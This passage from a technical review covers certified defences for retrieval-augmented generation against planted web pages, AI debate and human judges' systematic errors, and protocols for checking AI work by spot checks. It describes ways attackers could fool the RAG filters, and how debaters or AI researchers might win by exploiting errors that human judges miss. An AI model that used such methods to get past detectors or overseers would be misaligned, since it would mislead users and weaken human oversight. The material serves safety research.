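| Pages | Test | Undefended: no attack | Undefended: top page planted | Undefended: last page planted | ReliabilityRAG: no attack | ReliabilityRAG: top page planted | ReliabilityRAG: last page planted |
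|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | RealtimeQA | 77 | 49 | 64 | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| 10 | Natural Questions | 67 | 31 | 41 | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| 10 | Biographies | 81 | 66 | 10 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| 50 | RealtimeQA | 71 | 44 | 55 | 77 | 69 | 77 |
| 50 | Natural Questions | 65 | 30 | 49 | 69 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | Biographies | 81 | 75 | 10 | 81 | 76 | 78 |

The defence barely reduced performance when there was no attack, and with 50 pages it improved the answers to questions. It did particularly well on biographies, where RobustRAG with ten pages scored only 61 without an attack. But the theorem does not certify any of these results, which apply only to the particular attacks tested.

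Ranking protects the system when a planted page ranks low but leaves it vulnerable when the page ranks high. With Mistral and 50 pages, the final selection included the planted page for under 1% of questions when it ranked last and for 61% when it ranked first. That 61% is far higher than the page's initial weight of about 10% would suggest, because many of the other pages were irrelevant and the planted page counted for more once the system had dropped them.

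### Fooling the detector

Shen and colleagues' proof and simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent. An attacker would try to make them correlated. For example, a page with a vague enough answer might seem consistent with every honest page.

The researchers tried this by planting instructions to answer "A or B", where A is right and B is wrong. The detector rarely flags a contradiction between "A or B" and "A". When the planted page ranked first among 50 pages, it was selected for 72% of questions, compared with 61% in the ordinary attack. But accuracy didn't fall (58%, compared with 55% in the ordinary attack), because the model usually gave the plain answer found in the honest pages.

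A second test raises doubts about how much the detector contributes. The researchers flipped each of its verdicts with probability one half, which left no information in the graph. Mistral with ten pages still answered 51% to 55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, compared with 12% to 49% for the undefended system. Part of the protection may therefore come just from dropping pages, since a planted page is often among those dropped. A working detector raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 more points.

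An attacker could write a page that leads the model to the right answer when it reads the page alone and to a wrong one when other pages are present. For example, the page could tell the model to answer 1515 if it is the only document and 1492 otherwise. The theorem doesn't cover this attack. Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker with a particular goal must eventually contradict the honest pages, which exposes the malicious page to the detector. That reply is weak, because the detector checks only the answers that the model gives from each page alone. RobustRAG with single-page groups avoids the problem by never showing the model two pages together.

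### Filters that compare representations

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement between numerical representations of the pages instead of between answers. By default, the system retrieves eight pages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It finds the combination that lies closest to more than half of them, then gives the model a weighted average of those three pages' representations in place of their text.

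If one page is planted, 35 of the 56 combinations exclude it, which is a majority. If two are planted, only 20 exclude both, and the guarantee no longer applies. Grouping the pages in threes lowers the tolerance to one bad page in eight, whereas a vote over eight individual pages that would otherwise agree would withstand three altered ones.

The certificate limits the angle by which planted pages can turn the chosen representation. For GPT-5-mini, the average limit was between 52 and 71 degrees, depending on the dataset and the attack. Two representations 90 degrees apart have no similarity, so these limits leave plenty of room for the answer to change. For example, sentences naming Everest and Mount Fuji as the highest mountain may be separated by a much smaller angle. Tan and colleagues can show that the method also selects sound pages only by assuming that every combination with a planted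 page lies apart from the main cluster of sound combinations.

PRA-RAG does better against a known attack than its certificate suggests. With Mistral on Natural Questions, one planted page in eight cut the undefended system's accuracy from 61% to 26%, while PRA-RAG scored 62% under attack. PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time, compared with 46% for the undefended system. On HotpotQA, though, PRA-RAG scored only 37% under attack, while the undefended system scored 55% when there was no attack.

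RAGSentinel, a filter by Quan and colleagues, uses a second model that they assume the attacker can't access. This model reads the question alone, then with each page, and the filter records how each page shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic, and finds the centre of what remains using a version of the median that works on vectors. The main model then reads only the pages nearest the centre, at most half of the total.

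The proof that this method removes every planted page assumes that the honest pages cluster together and the planted ones lie far from all of them. A user can't check this assumption without knowing which pages are planted. When one page in ten was planted, the attack succeeded at most 11% of the time across three models, three datasets and three kinds of attack. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0 to 15 percentage points.

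The guarantee looks more fragile as more pages are planted. Once four of the ten were planted, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly, even though most pages were still honest. The theorem's other conditions get harder to meet as that majority shrinks, and here they evidently failed. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked, and these did only slightly better than ordinary ones. They leave open what happens if the attacker can query the second model. Since they use openly available models, the defence depends partly on keeping the choice secret.

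The table sets out what each of the four proofs covers.

| Method | What the proof covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The final answer to a test question | Enough sound pages support the answer |
| ReliabilityRAG | The choice of pages, with high probability | At most a fifth planted, and few detector errors, all independent |
| PRA-RAG | The shift in the chosen representation | Most combinations contain no planted page |
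| RAGSentinel | The choice of pages | Under half planted, and planted pages lie apart from honest ones |

Only RobustRAG's guarantee covers the final answer. In their last step, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel show the model several pages together, so a single planted page that gets through can still determine what the model writes.

### Too few useful pages

Planted pages can outvote honest ones when few of the honest pages answer the question, as in the four-to-three vote on the duchy. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the right answer appeared word for word in 31% of the retrieved pages for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. In a list of ten, that is two or three pages. Xiang and colleagues point out that unless the useful pages outnumber the planted ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably without outside knowledge.

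The remedy has to come at the retrieval stage, before the model reads anything. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defences that work there. Such defences could complement RobustRAG, since a vote that tolerates one bad page is more useful if fewer bad pages reach it. Xiang and colleagues name retrieval as an important place to extend their work.

### Answers spread over several pages

Reading each page separately also fails when no single page contains the answer. Suppose the question is where the architect of a town hall was born. If one page names the architect and another gives the architect's birthplace, a model that sees only one of them has to reply "I don't know".

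HotpotQA consists of questions that need more than one step of this kind. When Quan and colleagues ran RobustRAG without an attack, its accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than an undefended system's on HotpotQA and 6 to 11 points lower on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues found less consistent results on HotpotQA, where RobustRAG lowered one model's accuracy by 11 points and raised another's by two.

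ReliabilityRAG lets the model read its chosen pages together, but only after dropping any page that didn't answer the question on its own. Grouping the pages helps RobustRAG only if the two pages needed together are next to each other in the search results.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into single lookups and applying RobustRAG to each. This restores the guarantee for each lookup, but each one needs enough uncorrupted pages of its own.

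### Extra time

RobustRAG makes a separate model call for each page, though each call is short. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. On their own equipment, Quan and colleagues found RobustRAG five to seven times slower, while RAGSentinel roughly doubled the time to about one second. ReliabilityRAG raised Mistral's time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten pages, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds with 50.

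In the PRA-RAG paper's tests, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds and RobustRAG took about 26. PRA-RAG's running time rises quickly with the number of pages because it checks combinations of three pages, and 16 pages make 560 combinations. Checking all of them took over a minute per question, while checking a random 200 took about 12 seconds.

Shen and colleagues argue that a delay of under a second matters little in a system that then reasons at length about the pages. They also suggest using a smaller model to write the separate answers, although it might be more vulnerable to subtle attacks.

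### When honest pages disagree

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of corruption, but uncorrupted pages also disagree, for example when experts differ or facts change. If half of the uncorrupted pages on a medical treatment recommend it and half advise against it, RobustRAG's vote is tied, and one planted page can decide it. RAGSentinel may discard the smaller group of pages as outliers, even if that group has better evidence.

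When pages disagree, ReliabilityRAG keeps the larger group of pages that agree with each other or, in a tie, the group the search engine ranks higher. The user gets a consistent answer but isn't told that the other view existed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose that a future version look for several large consistent sets, then either summarise each view or ask the user to clarify the question.

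## What if human judges are all wrong about the same questions?

Defences that compare sources fail when all the sources make the same mistake, as human judges sometimes do. Repeating the question or asking more people does not correct a shared misconception, such as the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AISI post on human error mentioned earlier, Irving (2025) looks for a way around such errors when nobody knows which questions they affect. The post concerns AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim too complicated for a person to check directly. They break the claim into smaller ones until they reach a question that a human judge can answer.

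Debate is a shortcut for predicting the result of a much larger computation, in which people answer every smaller question and their answers are combined. Irving points out that systematic human bias can make even the full computation unsafe. A debate that perfectly predicts its result would then be unsafe too.

The post limits human errors to a share ε of questions, with common questions counting for more than rare ones. This limit covers only errors on questions that designers can't identify in advance. If designers know which questions people get wrong, they may be able to deal with those errors in other ways.

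### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Irving adds a rule to their debate:

1. Bob picks a set of questions to reject, which may make up at most a share ε of all questions.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If the debate puts a rejected question to the human judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Say there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may change the answers to ten. If Alice's argument rests on a majority of 15 human answers, all in her favour, Bob can defeat it by changing eight. If it rests on 25 such answers, he would have to change 13, so Alice wins. She can also combine weaker arguments. If she has four separate arguments, each sufficient by itself and each breakable with three changes, Bob would need 12 changes to break them all, so he can't.

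Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every change Bob is allowed to make.

The rule works because Bob can use his changes to correct the judges. If people are wrong about at most ten of the 1,000 questions, Bob can reject those answers and supply the right ones. Alice then can't win with a false claim that depends on human error.

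But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice may lose even when her claim is true. To be sure of winning with a true claim, she needs an argument that survives 20 wrong answers, ten from the judges and ten from Bob.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob can use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that a meaningful guarantee would still be possible, but he isn't confident.

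### A frozen copy of Bob

A debate could lead to so many different questions that Bob can't write down a list of the ones he rejects. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, a debate technique developed at OpenAI in 2019 and described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*. It replaces the list with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. Show Bob the claim, then save a copy of his state. This copy is Cliff.
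2. Draw questions at random, ask Cliff whether to reject each one, and check that the share rejected is no more than ε.
3. Start the debate. Whenever it reaches a question for the human judge, ask Cliff whether to reject it. If Cliff says yes, Bob may set the answer.

Cliff returns to the saved state before every question and so has no memory of earlier ones. Without this reset, Bob could wait to see which questions Alice's argument depended on and reject only those. The check in step 2 takes no human labour. Out of 10,000 sampled questions, a copy that rejects 1% will reject about 100 and a copy that rejects 2% about 200, a difference that is easy to detect.

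Cliff has to know what to reject before Alice has said anything. If she could argue for her claim in a hundred ways, Cliff needs a plan that covers the weak points of all of them. If Cliff overlooks a question that people get wrong, Alice may be able to win with a false claim. Irving acknowledges that this could demand too much foresight. He suggests building up Cliff's plan as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how. Different lines of argument can lead to the same question, so there is no simple way to divide Cliff's limited number of rejections among them.

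### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

The rule also has to specify which questions ε is a share of. Irving describes two options. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face. The other is the induced distribution, meaning the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

Human judges may err far more often on the questions debaters choose, because training rewards debaters for winning, and one way to win is to find questions that judges get wrong. For example, a debater who needs a judge to get a state capital wrong will ask about Pennsylvania, because many people think its capital is Philadelphia. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect something similar in research written by AI systems. Training on human approval makes the work look right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are mostly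 ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose nearly all the questions in a debate belong to a strange group that makes up only 0.5% of ordinary questions, and people get most of that group wrong. If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, the assumption about human error can still be true. This option is safe but may be useless, because Bob may reject the whole group, and then Alice can't win even with a true claim if all her arguments depend on it. If ε is instead 1% of the questions asked in debates, Bob can reject very few of them and Alice can win more often. But this option is unsafe because the assumption is now false, and Alice can win with false claims too.

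Developers can at least learn the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In either case, they still have to assume what share of questions people get wrong.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check. In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that ε can't be checked this way. Measuring an error rate means comparing human answers with true ones, and nobody knows the true answers to many of the questions people would face in a debate.

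Irving gave two replies. The first was that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more effort, for example when a team of experts spends longer on a question. Comparing these careful answers with ordinary ones on a sample of questions gives some information about ε if the sample comes from the right distribution, which is hard to know.

This method finds only the errors that extra effort corrects. If experts re-examine 500 answers and rightly change ten, that suggests an error rate of 2%. But if a shared misconception makes them miss errors in another 15 answers, the true rate is 5%.

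The second reply was that developers could raise ε until useful work on a task, such as AI safety research, starts to fail, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

The procedure gives the system about as much protection as the task allows, but that may not be enough. If useful work breaks down when the system must tolerate 3% of judgments being wrong, developers might settle on 2.5%. The guarantee would then fail if people were wrong about 5% of questions, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

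Dai's other objection was that few questions may have an argument that survives. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program halts, a problem no algorithm can solve in general. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program halts, and Bob can reject the oracle's answers for a share ε of all programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it.

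The analogy assumes that Bob picks his rejections after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. Suppose 10,000 equally common questions cover 1,000 topics, with ten human judgments on each topic, and Alice needs a strict majority on the topic under debate. With ε at 1%, Bob has 100 rejections. Even if all ten judgments favour Alice, he needs only five rejections to produce a tie. If he had to choose before learning the topic, he could block at most 20 of the 1,000 topics. However, he might then leave some human errors uncorrected, so the guarantee would no longer cover every claim.

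Dai's example is extreme because the oracle's information about other programs is almost no help with this one. People have more evidence on many questions, but a question about one new drug or one new AI system may resemble the halting example. All the questions that bear on it could easily make up less than 1% of those people ordinarily answer.

The proposal is therefore most promising where plenty of separate evidence supports a claim and experts can check a sample of human answers. It is least useful for new and obscure questions, which may be the ones people need the most help with.

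A single number also leaves out much of what psychologists know about human error. Roger Dearnaley commented on the post that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing questions beyond their ability, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true claims from false ones from how readily they say yes. Such a model could make some unknown errors known, leaving fewer for ε to cover.

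### Checking an AI's answer can increase confidence in its mistakes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people can catch an AI system's errors on subjects they don't know well. They recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants went through four steps:

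1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also got research suggestions from GPT-4 about how to check that answer.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

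Participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every suggestion.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

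These results weaken Irving's first reply to Dai, because here extra effort made people more confident in some wrong answers. They also suggest that errors clustered on the same questions. In the researchers' statistical model, confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. If everyone defers to the same AI system, they will all get the same questions wrong. The participants were not experts, and experts with more time might have found more of the mistakes.

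In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people answered questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Other experiments have found that people working with an AI system do better than either alone, but this doesn't prove that they catch its errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of questions and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, and the AI is right 70% of the time on both groups. The pair is right on 76% of questions, even though the person catches no errors on the questions they couldn't already answer. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On a test of factual knowledge, participants exchanged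 an average of 4.5 messages with the model when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. This may also be because harder questions led to longer conversations.

Full debates may help people more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. The rise on related topics, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant. Judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate, compared with error rates of a few percent in the examples above.

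Judges can also share a bias toward certain kinds of answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to reward dense text and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible. They disagreed about much else. A system trained on their ratings could learn to add references instead of improving its answers, and averaging the ratings would not remove the incentive.

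AI judges also share errors, so replacing people with them does not solve the problem. When all nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction.

### Work since the proposal

Researchers have developed the theory of debate further since 2025, but nobody seems to have tested the overwrite rule with trained debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a companion to Irving's post, assumes that human input is reliable enough on the questions judges will face. It suggests a related rule that would let debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, still presents this as an open question for prover-estimator debate, where one AI system breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true.

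The debate protocol by Li and colleagues treats the judge's final answer as correct, so it can detect when Alice misreports what people would say, but not when those people are wrong. Chen and colleagues do not establish which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes. A person checks an AI system's claim over several rounds, and the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Users of the method have to supply limits on both rates, so Dai's objection about measurement applies here too.

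UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes experiments on whether judges make fewer systematic errors if they discuss their answers, take more time or give less weight to answers they are unsure of. Researchers could run these experiments with people now. Testing Cliff with people is harder, because cross-examination requires saving and restoring a debater's mental state, which nobody can do with a human.

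## Does robustness make AI work cheaper to check?

Human judgment is expensive as well as fallible. Suppose an AI system reviews 10,000 contract clauses, predicts whether a lawyer would call each one sound, and draws a conclusion from its predictions. The developer can afford to have lawyers judge only a few dozen of the clauses. How much their judgments establish depends on how many of the predictions can be false without making the conclusion wrong.

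Suppose an AI system predicts whether each of a contract's 10,000 clauses is sound, and the contract passes only if every clause is. One false prediction is then enough to pass a bad contract. A lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and needs to read 9,900 for a 99% chance. Legal work is often this fragile. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But if the conclusion survives any 500 wrong predictions, the AI system has to falsify more than 500 to pass off a false conclusion, and a few dozen random checks will probably find one of them.

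### No shortcut for fragile tasks

Cryptographers have better methods than random reading for checking ordinary computations. They can prove in a few short messages that a long calculation was done correctly. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) shows that no such method works in general when the calculation consults an outside source. The paper models the source as a random oracle, which gives every possible question its own random answer. For some tasks that take t steps, a reliable checker has to ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to t, so checking saves little work compared with doing the task.

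The proof compares two situations that differ in only one of the oracle's answers, which makes the claim true in the first and false in the second. A dishonest AI in the second situation can pretend that answer is the opposite and send the checker the same messages an honest AI would send in the first. The checker can then tell the two situations apart only by asking the oracle the one question whose answer differs. A checker who asks 1% of the questions misses it about 99% of the time.

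Letting the AI and the checker exchange many messages does not help, and neither does assuming, as most cryptography does, that the AI has limited computing power. The theorem depends on answers revealing nothing about one another, but human answers follow patterns, so a checker who understood those patterns might do better.

### Committing to a record

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the task is ε-robust. Their simplest protocol uses a hash tree, which lets the AI commit to a long list without sending it. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The AI computes a fingerprint for each entry in the list, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To reveal one entry out of 10,000 later, the AI sends the entry and 14 other fingerprints, from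 which the checker can recompute the root. The protocol works as follows:

1. The AI carries out the task, records every question and answer, and sends the checker the root of the record's hash tree.
2. The AI proves that it knows a record with this root and that the claimed conclusion follows from it. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 does this in a few short messages, so the checker's software does not have to repeat the computation.
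3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
4. The checker puts each of these questions to the source, and accepts the conclusion only if every answer matches the record.

The AI sends the root first, so it can't adjust the record once it knows which entries the checker will examine. The second step needs no human judgment, because it uses the recorded answers in place of the source's. This step also confirms that each question is the one the task requires, given the earlier recorded answers. As in the town hall example, a correct answer to a misdirected question does not count as false.

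The task gives the right conclusion if at most a share ε of the recorded answers are false, so a false conclusion means that more than that share are false. With 10,000 judgments and ε = 5%, that is at least 501 false entries. The checker tests 40 entries at random, and the chance that none of them is false is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A second batch of 40 lowers this to less than 2%, and a third to about 0.2%.

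The next table shows how the number of checks depends on the errors a task tolerates. An excess means more false entries than that.

| Errors tolerated in 10,000 | Checks (2/ε) | Chance of missing an excess, at most | Checks needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 11% | 21 |
| 500 | 40 | 13% | 90 |
| 100 | 200 | 13% | 459 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 14% | 4,603 |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the task, so 40 would work equally well for a million judgments if the task still tolerated 5% of them being wrong. For a task that tolerates only one error in 10,000, the formula gives 20,000 checks, and the checker might as well verify everything.

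### Without cryptographic assumptions

The hash tree protects only against an AI that can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give a version that protects against an AI with unlimited computing power. It uses a type of proof in which the checker reads a few entries of a list and becomes convinced that the list is close to one that supports the conclusion.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, the protocol runs a separate proof for each level of questions. Without a root, the AI could rely on one version of the first-level answers in one proof and a different version in the next. To prevent this, the AI must start by sending a checksum of each level, computed with a Reed–Solomon code. Two different records that are both close to the same list have different checksums, so at most one nearby record matches the checksum the AI sent.

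With d levels of questions, this version requires the source to answer on the order of d/ε questions instead of 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. The checksums also get longer as the task tolerates more errors, while a hash root always has the same length. A larger ε therefore reduces the number of human judgments needed but can increase the checker's computing time.

### One question to a structured source

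Some sources have so much structure that a single question is enough, even if the task is fragile. Suppose the source's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so a dishonest AI can't change one answer without changing almost all the others. Barbara and colleagues say this is why their proof does not carry over to such sources.

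In Chen and colleagues' protocol for this case, the AI encodes its questions in a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in a second polynomial, F. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the conclusion follows from them. The checker then picks a random point u, and the AI reveals G(u) and F(u). The checker asks the source the single question G(u) and compares the answer with F(u).

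If even one recorded answer is false, F differs from the polynomial of true answers, and the two agree at no more points than the larger of their degrees. With 10,000 questions and a source of degree 100, they agree at no more than a million points. In a field with a trillion elements, a false record therefore passes at most one time in a million.

However, G(u) is almost never one of the real questions. If the real questions are contract clauses, G(u) will be a meaningless string that no lawyer can judge. Someone can extend a database to a polynomial that has values at such artificial points, but computing one of these values generally takes a pass through the whole database, and the checker has to trust whoever does it. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards handling sources that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

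### Human errors use up the same allowance

These protocols compare the AI's record with the source's answers. If a lawyer overlooks a flaw in a clause and the AI predicted that they would, the entry passes. A checker can establish at most that the conclusion follows from what people would say.

Whether the conclusion is also right depends on how often people are wrong. For questions fixed in advance, the share that people get wrong plus the share of undetected false entries must be at most ε. If ε is 5% and lawyers misjudge 3% of clauses, only 2% is left for false entries, and the checker needs 100 checks instead of 40. If lawyers misjudge 4.9%, the checker needs 2,000. At exactly 5%, the checker has to verify every entry, and above 5%, even verifying every entry can't guarantee that the conclusion is right.

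When later questions depend on earlier answers, the relevant human error rate is the one on the questions in the AI's record. A few early false entries could steer the task towards questions that people often get wrong, so the AI has some control over how much of the allowance human error uses up.

Exact matching also penalises an AI for correctly judging clauses that people misjudge. Suppose lawyers misjudge 3% of clauses and the AI records the correct answers. A checker that samples 40 clauses will then find at least one mismatch about 70% of the time and reject the accurate record. An AI that predicted the lawyers' mistakes would pass every time. The rule that lets an opponent overwrite human answers is meant to deal with such mistakes, but it requires a second AI.

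### An opponent who points to the error

A second AI can also make fragile tasks easy to check. In debate, Alice writes out her whole computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, so the judge only has to examine that step. The 2024 work on doubly-efficient debate proves that a fixed number of human judgments is enough, however long the task. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the judge reads. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob disputes, and three for the values of that step and its two inputs. The impossibility theorem does not apply because it concerns a single AI, and here an opponent tells the checker where to look.

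But Bob has to find the error. The 2026 result assumes that both debaters can compute anything. The 2024 protocol needs only realistic computing power, but Alice has to write out the full argument, which may be enormous. She could instead split her claim into a few sub-claims, let Bob choose one, split that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. This makes the debate much shorter, but it allows obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In these, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

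Barnes's example is a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims it has no factors, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says each interval contains none. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, which nobody can do efficiently, so he can only guess and will probably be wrong.

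### Debate with a limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims and on a cap ρ for fractional block sensitivity, the measure of how well a few errors can hide. Then, at each level:

1. Alice splits her current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to the answer she is defending, or she loses.
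2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above the cap, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using the weights from that calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

If Alice defends a false answer, Bob's draw lands on another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. To see why, let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Correcting every answer in B would change the rule's result to the correct answer, so B is a nonempty sensitive block. Bob's inspection plan hits any such block with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, Alice therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

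Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which sub-claims are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from him. In the primes example, her argument is an AND because it needs every interval to be free of factors. The fractional block sensitivity of this AND equals the number of intervals, and Alice loses immediately if that number is above the cap.

A vote among 99 sub-claims that splits two to one has a ρ of about 4. The table compares the number of runs needed, in the worst case, to catch a false claim once on average with the number of human judgments in the full tree.

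| Levels (d) | ρᵈ, with ρ = 4 | qᵈ, with q = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |

With five levels, catching a false claim 99% of the time takes about 4,700 runs, each ending in one human judgment. That is a lot of work for one claim, but far less than 9.5 billion judgments.

The single-AI protocol needs no opponent, but it would need more checks than debate. If every vote in the five-level tree splits two to one, an adversary can flip the conclusion by changing 17⁵ of the bottom answers, about 1.4 million, or 0.015% of the total. Reducing the chance of a miss to 13% would take about 13,400 random spot checks, compared with about 2,050 debate runs. The AI would also have to produce and commit to all 9.5 billion entries, whereas Alice answers only 495 sub-claims in each debate run.

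### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.8ρᵈ judgments, or 819 in the five-level example, to be right at least 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree from the start and has help from an honest Bob.

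The proof resembles the one for a single AI. No matter how the checker spreads its questions over the bottom of the tree, there is a set of answers that it is unlikely to ask about and that would flip the conclusion if they all changed, so it can't reliably tell whether they have.

The bound counts both the judgments Bob looks up himself and those the human makes, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the human judges very little but Bob has to go through the whole record.

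The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what people would say about a question is to ask them. Classical proof systems achieve more by working with the code of a computation. Li and colleagues think doing the same with human judgment is implausible, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow a better protocol. For example, people answer related questions in related ways, a regularity that a black box lacks.

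### Estimating probabilities instead

An earlier protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), handles obfuscated arguments differently. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the end, a human judgment shows who was closer. In the primes example, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the intervals. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong.

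Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument is stable. A step is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability δ of being answered wrongly, even if the errors tend to occur together. With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion is an AND of 99 true sub-claims, the same 1% can mean a 99% chance of error. The paper's original version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

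Stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments. In both, an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest Alice win.

Prover-estimator debate protects against false claims only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues' protocol has a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

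The older protocol is also harder to scale. The proven bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten and impractically large for 99. The protocol also guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or 1/4,096 with five levels and ρ = 4. Bob's estimates must be precise enough to detect such a small payoff, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the precision required.

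### Tasks without a written procedure

Nobody seems to have tested these protocols with trained AI systems and human judges. Chen and colleagues list two basic questions for experiments: which realistic tasks are robust enough, and whether the protocols can run efficiently. Efficiency is a serious concern if a language model combines the answers, because the AI would then have to prove that it ran the model correctly. A large model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it writes.

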